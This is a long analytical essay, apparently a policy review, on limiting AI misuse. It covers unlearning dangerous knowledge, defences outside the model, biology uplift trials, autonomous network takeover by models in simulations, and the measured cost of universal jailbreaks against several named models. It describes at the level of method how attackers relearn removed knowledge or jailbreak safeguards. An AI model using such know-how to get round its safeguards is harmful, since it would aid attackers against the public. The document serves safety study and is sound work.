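Newer work tries to apply the idea to existing models. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many small networks and a router that chooses a few of them for each piece of text. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving dangerous knowledge into a few designated experts that the developer can then remove. Training on dangerous text changes only those experts, while training on general text runs without them and changes only the others, which gradually lose the dangerous knowledge they hold. The developer would not have to train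 a new model. However, the parts that process every text are left unchanged, so any dangerous knowledge in them would remain.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method meant to make relearning harder. A model contains many gates, which determine how strongly a signal passes through. Training can adjust a gate only if a small change to its input changes its output. For the type of gate in this study, the slope of the output is 0.5 when the input is 0, but only about −0.0004 when the input is −10. The method first teaches a copy of the model the forbidden subject to find which gates matter for it. In the original model, it then pushes the inputs of those gates far below zero, where further training hardly affects them. Someone who has the model's parameters could still try to replace the sealed gates or find an unsealed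 route to the knowledge.

### What an ignorant model can still do

A model can use information it never learned if somebody puts the information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, giving the models a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, but no defence held when an attacker also trained the model further. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

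*Deep Ignorance* replies that an attacker who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing for the paper's own test, because the questions were designed so that a non-expert could easily answer them with the summary. It is less convincing for a leading model with a search engine, which could read 40 papers, notice where they contradict each other and explain which method suits the attacker's equipment. Removing knowledge may therefore be least effective for the models that would be most useful to an attacker.

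A capable model may also work out what is missing. A cook who has never seen a recipe for mayonnaise, but who knows that egg yolk can hold oil and water together, will probably manage to make it after a few attempts. The experiments used small models, so they can't show how much a strong reasoner would work out. A model can't deduce facts that come only from experiments, such as how a particular virus behaves in an animal. But as models get better at filling gaps, developers have to remove more of the surrounding subject, which leaves the model less useful to honest biologists.

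Some abilities can't be removed without ruining the product. As the Fable dispute showed, a model that can't find security flaws can't repair them either. OpenAI's tests suggest that hacking depends closely on general skill. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher at finding and reporting software flaws than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained specially for security. The company thinks this was partly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. Sol also did best on a difficult test of writing exploits under the standard conditions. To remove these skills, a developer would have to remove much of the model's programming ability.

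### Where the two proposals work together

The two proposals can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A model without virology is no use to a virologist, but Shilov and colleagues point out that their method produces two models from a single training run, so the developer can give the public the version without the reserved part and give approved researchers the version with it. As with Wybitul's expert modules, the advantage over a filter is that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the public version doesn't contain. *Deep Ignorance* suggests a cheaper arrangement for hosted models, in which the developer trains only a filtered model and lets it consult a database of sensitive papers when a trusted user asks. This relies on the model's ability to use what it reads, which is a weakness when an attacker supplies the text.

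This combination could come close to a complete solution for knowledge that is specific, hard to find elsewhere, difficult to deduce and useful to few people, most of whom already have credentials. Some details of how to make pathogens more dangerous probably meet these conditions, and parts of weapons design may too. But somebody would still have to guard the full version of the model against thieves and insiders, and nobody has yet shown that removal works in a model as capable as the leading ones.

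Computer security meets almost none of the conditions. The skill is general, much of the information is public, and those who need help include every small company with a website. Controlling access can still be worthwhile, mainly to gain time. Anthropic, for example, describes Project Glasswing as a chance for defenders to find and fix flaws before similar models become generally available or reach attackers.

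## The case for defences outside the model

When a software company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, nobody can exploit that flaw in their copies any more. It makes no difference which model an attacker uses, whether he has jailbroken it, or whether he uses AI at all. Some people think most of the effort against misuse should go into defences like this, which act when an attacker tries to use what a model has given him.

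### Four recommendations

Narayanan and Kapoor reached this view from their argument that a model lacks the context to recognise harmful requests. *AI safety is not a model property* makes four recommendations:

- Put the main defences against misuse outside the model, where attackers use its output.
- Judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.
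- Use red teams for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. There is no point in asking them whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes.
- Have outsiders lead that work.

The last recommendation is about incentives. A developer that finds a dangerous answer can train the model not to give it. But a developer that builds the best hacking system it can from its own model may learn that it can't stop the model from being useful to hackers. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers would prefer not to find out. That now looks too pessimistic, since Anthropic tested how well Mythos could hack, published results and restricted the model.

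Narayanan and Kapoor would also keep reviewing accounts after the fact. A human analyst has more evidence than a filter does, and can study an account with a patience that they think no automatic check can match. The risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may also deter some people.

### What Rescorla would do instead

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, because they can download an open-weight model and undo its refusal training without making it much less capable. Safeguards can at most force these users to supply their own computers and accept results slightly behind those of the leading models.

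He therefore looks for a remedy in each area where people misuse AI, and none of his remedies is complete.

| Misuse | What Rescorla recommends | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Fake explicit images | Large AI and social media platforms block them | Specialised sites and private copies of models remain |
| Disinformation | Publishers attach cryptographic proof of origin to genuine pictures and recordings | Few devices add it, and ordinary editing breaks it |
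| Fraud with cloned voices or faces | Phone and video services authenticate callers | Fraudsters hurry people into skipping the usual checks |
| Cyberattacks | Governments and industry secure critical systems and widely used open-source software first | Attackers have similar tools for finding flaws |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Authorities restrict ingredients and watch for attempts to get them | Many ingredients are easy to buy |

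His argument is about skilled and well-funded attackers, so it does not settle whether safeguards on hosted models, which he calls "modestly effective", are worth having against everyone else.

### Phishing

Suppose a criminal wants to steal secret designs from an arms manufacturer, and a model has written him a perfect phishing email to one of the company's engineers. He still needs the engineer's address, a mail system that delivers the email, an engineer who follows the link in it, an account with access to the designs, and a buyer who can use them.

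Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use much the same case to distinguish three kinds of measure. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example by keeping staff contact details private. Defence makes the attempt more likely to fail. The company can warn staff about suspicious emails, or require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack. The company might keep some false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what he has bought.

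Mail providers are well placed to stop phishing because their filters have information that the model lacked when it wrote the email. A filter can check where a link leads, whether the sender has written before, and whether thousands of other people received nearly the same message. Narayanan and Kapoor call email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses the best defences against phishing and think these have become pretty good over two decades, but they give no figures.

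A carefully personalised email is harder to catch than spam. If only one person receives it, there are no similar messages to compare it with, and a web address created that morning won't be on any blocklist. AI makes such emails easy to write, so older results on email filtering may not hold.

Criminals can also avoid email. Rescorla cites a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after a deepfake of her daughter told her she was in legal trouble. A mail filter can't stop that kind of fraud, but a bank may be able to. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme, describes a criminal who took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Claude Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the resulting $1.5 million transfer.

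### Software flaws

An attacker can exploit a software flaw only on systems that still have it. The developer can write a patch to fix the flaw, but the patch protects only users who install it.

AI has made finding flaws much faster than repairing them. In about a month, Anthropic and some 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many of those flaws the company had reported by 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated the count.

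| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these will turn out to be false alarms, and in May Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that it probably missed some patches. It also admitted that its reports were adding work to an already overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

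Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard showed 421 patches in September but Anthropic's detailed list contained only 202. He also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his comparison. If he is right, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, though still large.

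False alarms also take up experts' time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the encryption project OpenSSL received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Only about one report in ten led to a published vulnerability over the past year. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that the widely used project curl stopped paying for reports because so many were worthless, and that Google has suspended its open-source reward programme.

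A patch protects people only once they install it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes a report by IBM and Red Hat that cites two studies of this delay. In one, companies took an average of 55 days to fix serious flaws in their applications. In the other, half of the flaws in third-party components were still there after 358 days. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what the patch fixed. Rushing patches is risky too. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, which may have happened because companies rushed their patches.

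Defenders can patch faster when they own the code. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because, according to Anthropic, they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Rescorla still doubts that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers with similar tools discover the same ones. He thinks Mozilla's repairs to Firefox don't show that they can, because Mozilla had the model before attackers did.

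He suggests using AI to rewrite old programs in languages such as Rust, which prevent most errors in how a program uses memory. Such rewrites used to cost too much, but Claude Fable helped engineers move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust in less than two weeks. The new code may contain other flaws, though, and there is too much of it for people to review carefully.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

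Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence needs the DNA. People usually order DNA from a synthesis company, which can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

A DNA synthesis company has several advantages over a filter on a chatbot. It can take days to decide and knows where the parcel is going. An order for part of a smallpox genome is also much less ambiguous than a question about how viruses enter cells. If a vaccine laboratory places such an order, the company can phone and ask why.

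The AI policy researcher Helen Toner wants more screening of this kind in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. So do Kapoor and Narayanan in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also propose that trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps.

Screening has some predictable gaps. Rescorla notes that AI might help someone design a variant that laboratories' controls don't catch. An attacker could divide an order among several companies, much as he might divide a question among several chatbots, and the pieces might be too short to arouse suspicion. He could also look for a company that doesn't screen, or make the DNA himself if he had the equipment. Screening would not stop someone who took a pathogen from nature or from a laboratory's freezer.

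These writers base their case for screening on what an attacker needs, and none gives a measured detection rate. Toner would back up screening with disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and facilities for making vaccines quickly, all of which would also help in a natural pandemic.

### How long there is to adapt

Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to fail sometimes and recommend preparing society to absorb the harm. But preparation takes time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood.

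Toner explains why it may be hard to stop a dangerous AI ability from spreading. Training the best model costs more every year, but the cost of matching any *given* level of ability falls fast. When a model first needs a world-class computing centre, an equivalent can often run on a laptop with a good graphics chip only a couple of years later. A government that wanted to contain the ability would therefore have to watch more and more people. Toner would treat the time before it spreads as an "adaptation buffer", which starts when experts can clearly see the ability coming and ends when it is widely available. Better forecasts make the buffer start earlier, and delaying the release of open-weight models makes it end later.

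In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If flaws in third-party components have a half-life of 358 days, users would fix only about a fifth of them during a four-month gap.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out when giving defenders early access succeeds. They must put their protection in place before attackers find an equivalent model, and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of *μ* per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year, and public release comes after *τ* years. If both rates are constant, the chance that defenders finish in time is

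*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

If defenders need six months on average (*μ* = 2), attackers need a year (*λ* = 1) and release comes after six months (*τ* = 0.5), the chance is about 52%. If defenders also need a year, it falls to 32%. These numbers are invented, but judging by this example, faster deployment can matter as much as a longer delay.

Commey adds that withholding a model may delay the wrong people, because a foreign intelligence agency might steal it or use a rival model, while a small hospital would go without. He doesn't conclude that developers should release everything, since that would also help less capable criminals and nobody could undo the release.

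On this view, how dangerous a model is depends partly on how well society has prepared for it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this idea in its test for releasing a model, so whether the model's abilities are acceptable can depend on whether the society can absorb the harm.

### Who pays

The developer earns money from the model, but other people pay for most of these defences. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a great burden on society. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. According to Kumari, IBM and Red Hat estimated that repairing one hypothetical flaw in a Java component separately in 285,000 applications could take 5.7 million hours of work and cost $712.5 million. Volunteers who maintain open-source software give up their evenings to do this work.

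Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost but see no legal way to make them do so. As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, following the legal principle that whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply should be responsible for it.

Much of this spending was arguably overdue. The flaws were in the software before Mythos found them, and repairing them also protects people from criminals who don't use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would be worse in the end, because a government would need ever wider control over what people may build and publish.

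They acknowledge that governments neglect the cheaper course because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. The schools, hospitals and small public bodies that most need better defences are also among the least able to pay for them. This is a serious weakness in the case, because defences won't stop attackers unless someone funds them.

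### When nothing comes after the output

A man who makes a fake nude picture of a colleague can do harm just by showing it to someone, so defenders have no software flaw to patch or ingredient to withhold.

Platforms can remove some of these pictures, but Rescorla thinks they can't completely stop people from distributing them. Systems that look for images of child abuse typically compare pictures with a database of known ones, so they miss newly generated images. When Mr. Deepfakes, a site for deepfake pornography, closed in 2025, the activity seems to have moved to other sites without declining overall.

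The model is the better place to act in this case. Rescorla believes hosted models can largely avoid making explicit images, because software can already detect nudity. But anyone can run an open-weight image generator without these restrictions, so the two kinds of defence together leave a large gap.

### Whether outside defences could be complete

An email filter is as much a technical safeguard as a prompt filter, so when Narayanan and Kapoor write that misuse has no technical fix, they can only mean that it has none inside the model. Other measures outside the model, such as prosecution and compensation, are not technical.

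Some technical defences outside the model completely block a particular method of attack. Once installed, a patch for a software flaw stops every attacker who relies on that flaw and barely inconveniences honest users, which no filter on a chatbot can match. A physical security key that checks a website's address before logging in can make a stolen password useless, but a criminal can still persuade an employee to send him the money. Mozilla's Bobby Holley argues that software contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders will eventually remove them all. Rescorla accepts that this may happen one day but expects attackers to stay ahead in the short term. Programmers also keep writing new code, which contains new flaws.

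Defences outside the model are most promising against harms that require something scarce. Rescorla mentions an experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon using only published literature. The knowledge was available long before chatbots, yet terrorists have not built such a bomb, in large part because they can't get the enriched uranium or plutonium. Few honest people need these materials, so controlling them comes close to satisfying both halves of the definition of a complete solution. That control also took a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, as Kapoor and Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Biological weapons offer no equally good place to intervene, because pathogens reproduce themselves and ordinary laboratories use much of the same equipment.

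## Does potential harm grow with capability?

Whether potential harm grows with capability depends on the field. Better AI models find more previously unknown software flaws, but they don't make enriched uranium any easier to get. This matters to anyone who relies on partial safeguards, which are enough only while the harm they fail to prevent stays bounded.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that harm grows with capability may mean any of three things:

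- Tasks: a more capable model can do more harmful things.
- Uplift: it gives attackers more help beyond what their other tools give them.
- Total harm: it leaves people worse off, even after defenders have used it too.

It is hard to dispute that more capable models can do more harmful tasks, since a model that gets better at biology or programming in general also gets better at the harmful uses. But they don't necessarily provide more uplift, meaning help beyond what people already have. A model that learns to write convincing phishing emails gives no uplift to a criminal who already had another model that could write them.

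More uplift doesn't imply more total harm either. Suppose a widely used program contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and criminals find and exploit 2% of them a year, or 20. A new model triples their rate to 6%. If only the criminals had the model, they would exploit 60. But if the program's developers used it first and repaired 750 flaws, the criminals would exploit 6% of the remaining 250, or 15, which is fewer than the original 20. If the developers repaired only 500, the criminals would exploit 30.

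In general, if a model multiplies attackers' success by *u*, and defenders close a share *d* of the openings before the attackers get to them, the harm is multiplied by

*u* × (1 − *d*).

Harm therefore falls only if *d* is greater than 1 − 1/*u*. As models get stronger, defenders have to close a larger share of the openings to keep harm from rising. They have to close two thirds to offset a tripling and 90% to offset a tenfold increase.

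### How to estimate marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for estimating a model's marginal risk. They wrote them for open-weight models, but the steps work for any model:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
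3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk, given that background.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They conclude that none of the six was enough by itself to show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong.

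Evidence that people have used AI for harm does not by itself show that AI increased the risk. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, among other things to design explosive devices. But Boko Haram was setting off bombs long before it had chatbots, and finding out what the models added is much harder than finding out that they were used.

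Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, one of which was fake sexual images. People had been making these with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. Open-weight image generators still added risk, because someone can adapt them to a particular victim and people without expertise can then use the result. A generator that runs on a phone is good enough to cause this harm, so a more capable one adds comparatively little risk.

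They judged that using open-weight models to find software flaws posed a low marginal risk. In 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully automated this work with such models, and defenders could use the same tools. But under the sixth step, they listed the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Mythos has since made that assumption much less reliable.

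The result also depends on what the developer compares the model with. If each new model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one did, no single release looks dangerous, but after ten releases the chance of success is 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰). A developer that compares each model only with the previous one will never notice this increase, so it should also compare the model with using no AI.

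### Novices in a laboratory

AI models have outperformed most biologists on written tests for some time. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran to find out what this meant for work in a laboratory.

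From June to August 2025, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, took part in a trial, each attending up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without filtering.

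Three of the tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received a goal, a stocked laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions for these tasks. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

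Hong and colleagues found more signs of an effect when they looked at smaller parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

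The effect was much larger on tasks that required no lab work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

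| Measure | Success with AI ÷ success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |
| A typical laboratory task (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |
| All three core laboratory tasks, as observed (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

The studies used different people and problems, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, tests on a computer seem to be a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, which suggests that the novices were also failing to get the best out of the models.

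### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The usual explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If this explanation is right, better models won't do much for novices, whose lack of skill will still limit what they can do.

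A later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, gives a less comforting explanation, based on the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and then join them. The original records showed that 56 people had requested the correct pieces but only 12 had made the correct product, so the problem seemed to be in the lab work.

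But many of the 56 requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Going by the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 41% rather than 21%. The rate for novices in general may be lower, since people who chose correctly may also have worked more carefully. But choosing the pieces was a computational problem, and the models had often given bad advice on it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find a larger effect.

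Jia, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also think people rely too much on novices' lack of skill. They distinguish manual techniques, which take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

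The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But after eight weeks, about 94% of all participants had not completed the three core tasks. An attacker may have more time, but Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be in reality by supplying the laboratory and materials and letting people do the tasks separately.

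The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training. METR points out that the trial tested only novices doing standard laboratory work, not a team of experts designing something new. Experts have less to learn from a model, but they can tell when it is wrong, so they may become dangerous with its help before novices do.

The danger may grow more slowly than the uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. This estimate is an opinion, though, and forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the 2025 trial. Their predictions for completing the core tasks were 27% with AI and 12%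 without.

### Simulated attacks on networks

Computer attacks require no laboratory work, so a model can carry out the whole attack. The AI Security Institute measures models' ability to do this on simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

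In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was the first to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system. Ten attempts are too few to make much of the difference between 3 and 6 network takeovers, but no earlier model had completed Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts, so within weeks Anthropic was no longer the only developer with a model that could do it.

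These results are strong evidence for the claim about tasks. They also suggest a good deal of uplift, since attackers who can rent 20 hours of skilled work don't need the skill themselves. But The Decoder notes in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. A real company might notice the intruder at step 5. The institute is building harder tests with active defences.

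Other tests of hacking have similar limits. In one, models had to turn a known way of triggering a flaw into a working exploit. According to Siddik, Mythos Preview managed this for 157 of 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120. He warns that such scores don't estimate real-world risk.

There is less evidence about total harm. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet no catastrophe followed its release. The absence of a catastrophe counts against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about the models' hacking abilities, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and criminals may need months to make use of a new tool.

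Defenders gain from the same models, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox showed. Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to expect defenders to gain more than attackers: defenders have better access to their own systems and can have a model watch every part of them for signs of an intruder. However, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed.

By November 2026, 12% of Anthropic's open-source reports had a known patch. If defenders had closed the same share of all flaws, then by the formula above, that would offset an increase of only about 14% in attackers' success. This rough estimate is too pessimistic if attackers don't yet have a comparable model, and too optimistic if users are slow to install the patches.

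### What developers' thresholds measure

Leading developers set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating for cybersecurity.

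Anthropic's biological thresholds rely partly on trials with people. Zhang and colleagues note that novices did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon when they had Claude's help, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision in 2025 to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. The participants only had to make plans, so the result is closer to the computer-based tests than to the laboratory trial.

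Thresholds like these describe which tasks a model could help an attacker do and how much it would help, but they leave out what defenders would do with it. A high rating is therefore a good reason to build safeguards, but it doesn't predict how much harm the model will cause. For example, a developer could correctly rate a model Critical even if releasing it would reduce total harm because defenders would use it first and use it well.

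Developers are also losing a cheap way to show that a model is below a threshold. METR explains that when models did worse than experts on biology tests, a company could use the scores to help rule out serious risk. Now that models do better than the experts, the tests can't rule it out, but the laboratory trial showed that a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous either. Laboratory trials are more informative, but they are slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running.

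METR would therefore run such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests. The University of Virginia has begun a similar project. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, Stephen Turner and his colleagues will examine how well test scores track what people can do in a laboratory. METR adds that developers shouldn't wait for the results before building safeguards, which take months to develop.

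### What still limits the damage

When safeguards fail, other limits on the harm remain, and some are stronger than others.

| Harm | What limits it now | What a better model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Criminals' time, victims' money, banks that stop payments | One criminal can deceive many people at once |
| Fake intimate images | Very little | Not much, since small models are good enough |
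| Attacks on networks | Scarce skill, and defenders who notice | The model supplies most of the skill |
| Chemical weapons | Ingredients, production and dispersal | Better instructions, but the same need for ingredients |
| Known pathogens | Laboratory skill, time and access to the DNA | Fewer mistakes and faster learning |
| New pathogens | Expert judgement and repeated experiments | Unknown |

The limit on how much harm one chemical attack can do looks fairly secure. Biosecurity experts often mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995. The Irish Times reports that the attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. Sarin doesn't spread from one victim to the next, so doing ten times the damage would take roughly ten times as much sarin or a much better way to release it.

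A pathogen that spreads between people has no such limit. Once someone releases it, the harm no longer depends on how much they made. Our main protection is that few people can make one, and the reanalysis of the 2025 trial suggests that some of this protection came from the models' mistakes. This is the cap I would least like to rely on, because it is the one a better model is most likely to remove.

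It is also unclear how dangerous a new pathogen could be. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* reports that 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked, and that some reproduced faster than the natural virus. These viruses cannot infect people, their genomes are tiny, and all are close relatives of natural viruses, so the experiment does not show that anyone could design a human virus more dangerous than natural ones. It does demonstrate that an AI system can design a working virus. Because the researchers used models trained on DNA, limits on general-purpose chatbots would not have stopped them.

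Defenders can also use AI in biology. The UK government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will work on medicines and vaccines as well as preventing misuse. But defence is slower in biology than in computing. A software company can send out a patch the day it is written, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and the disease spreads in the meantime.

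Attacks on networks lie somewhere in between. Each one usually damages one organisation, which can restore its systems from backups. But many organisations run the same software on the same processors. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that put a large share of the world's computers at risk because so many used chips from Intel and ARM. An attacker who found a comparable flaw with a model's help could hit thousands of organisations before any of them had a patch. Tests on one simulated network can't measure how much damage that would do.

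## How much effort do present safeguards demand of an attacker?

Clymer and colleagues built their example safety case around a novice who has less than $30,000 and gives up if an attack takes too long. Testers have measured how much money and time it takes to get past real safeguards, and the results vary greatly with the company, the kind of misuse and the tester.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

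FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, runs the AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks leading models by how much it costs to break their safeguards. For the first edition, in the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half of the requests asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed that half.

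The researchers then randomly combined known jailbreaking techniques into 1,000 candidates, and an experienced tester put together another 500. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it got usable answers to at least three quarters of the requests in a domain.

Sixty-three of the random candidates were universal jailbreaks for Grok, and 18 were for Gemini. The average amount spent was about $58 per Grok jailbreak found and $278 per Gemini jailbreak. The experienced tester did far better, with 385 of 500 candidates working on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the 1,500 candidates worked on Fable or Sol.

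An average of this kind can mislead, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and ten successes may be ten versions of the same trick. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

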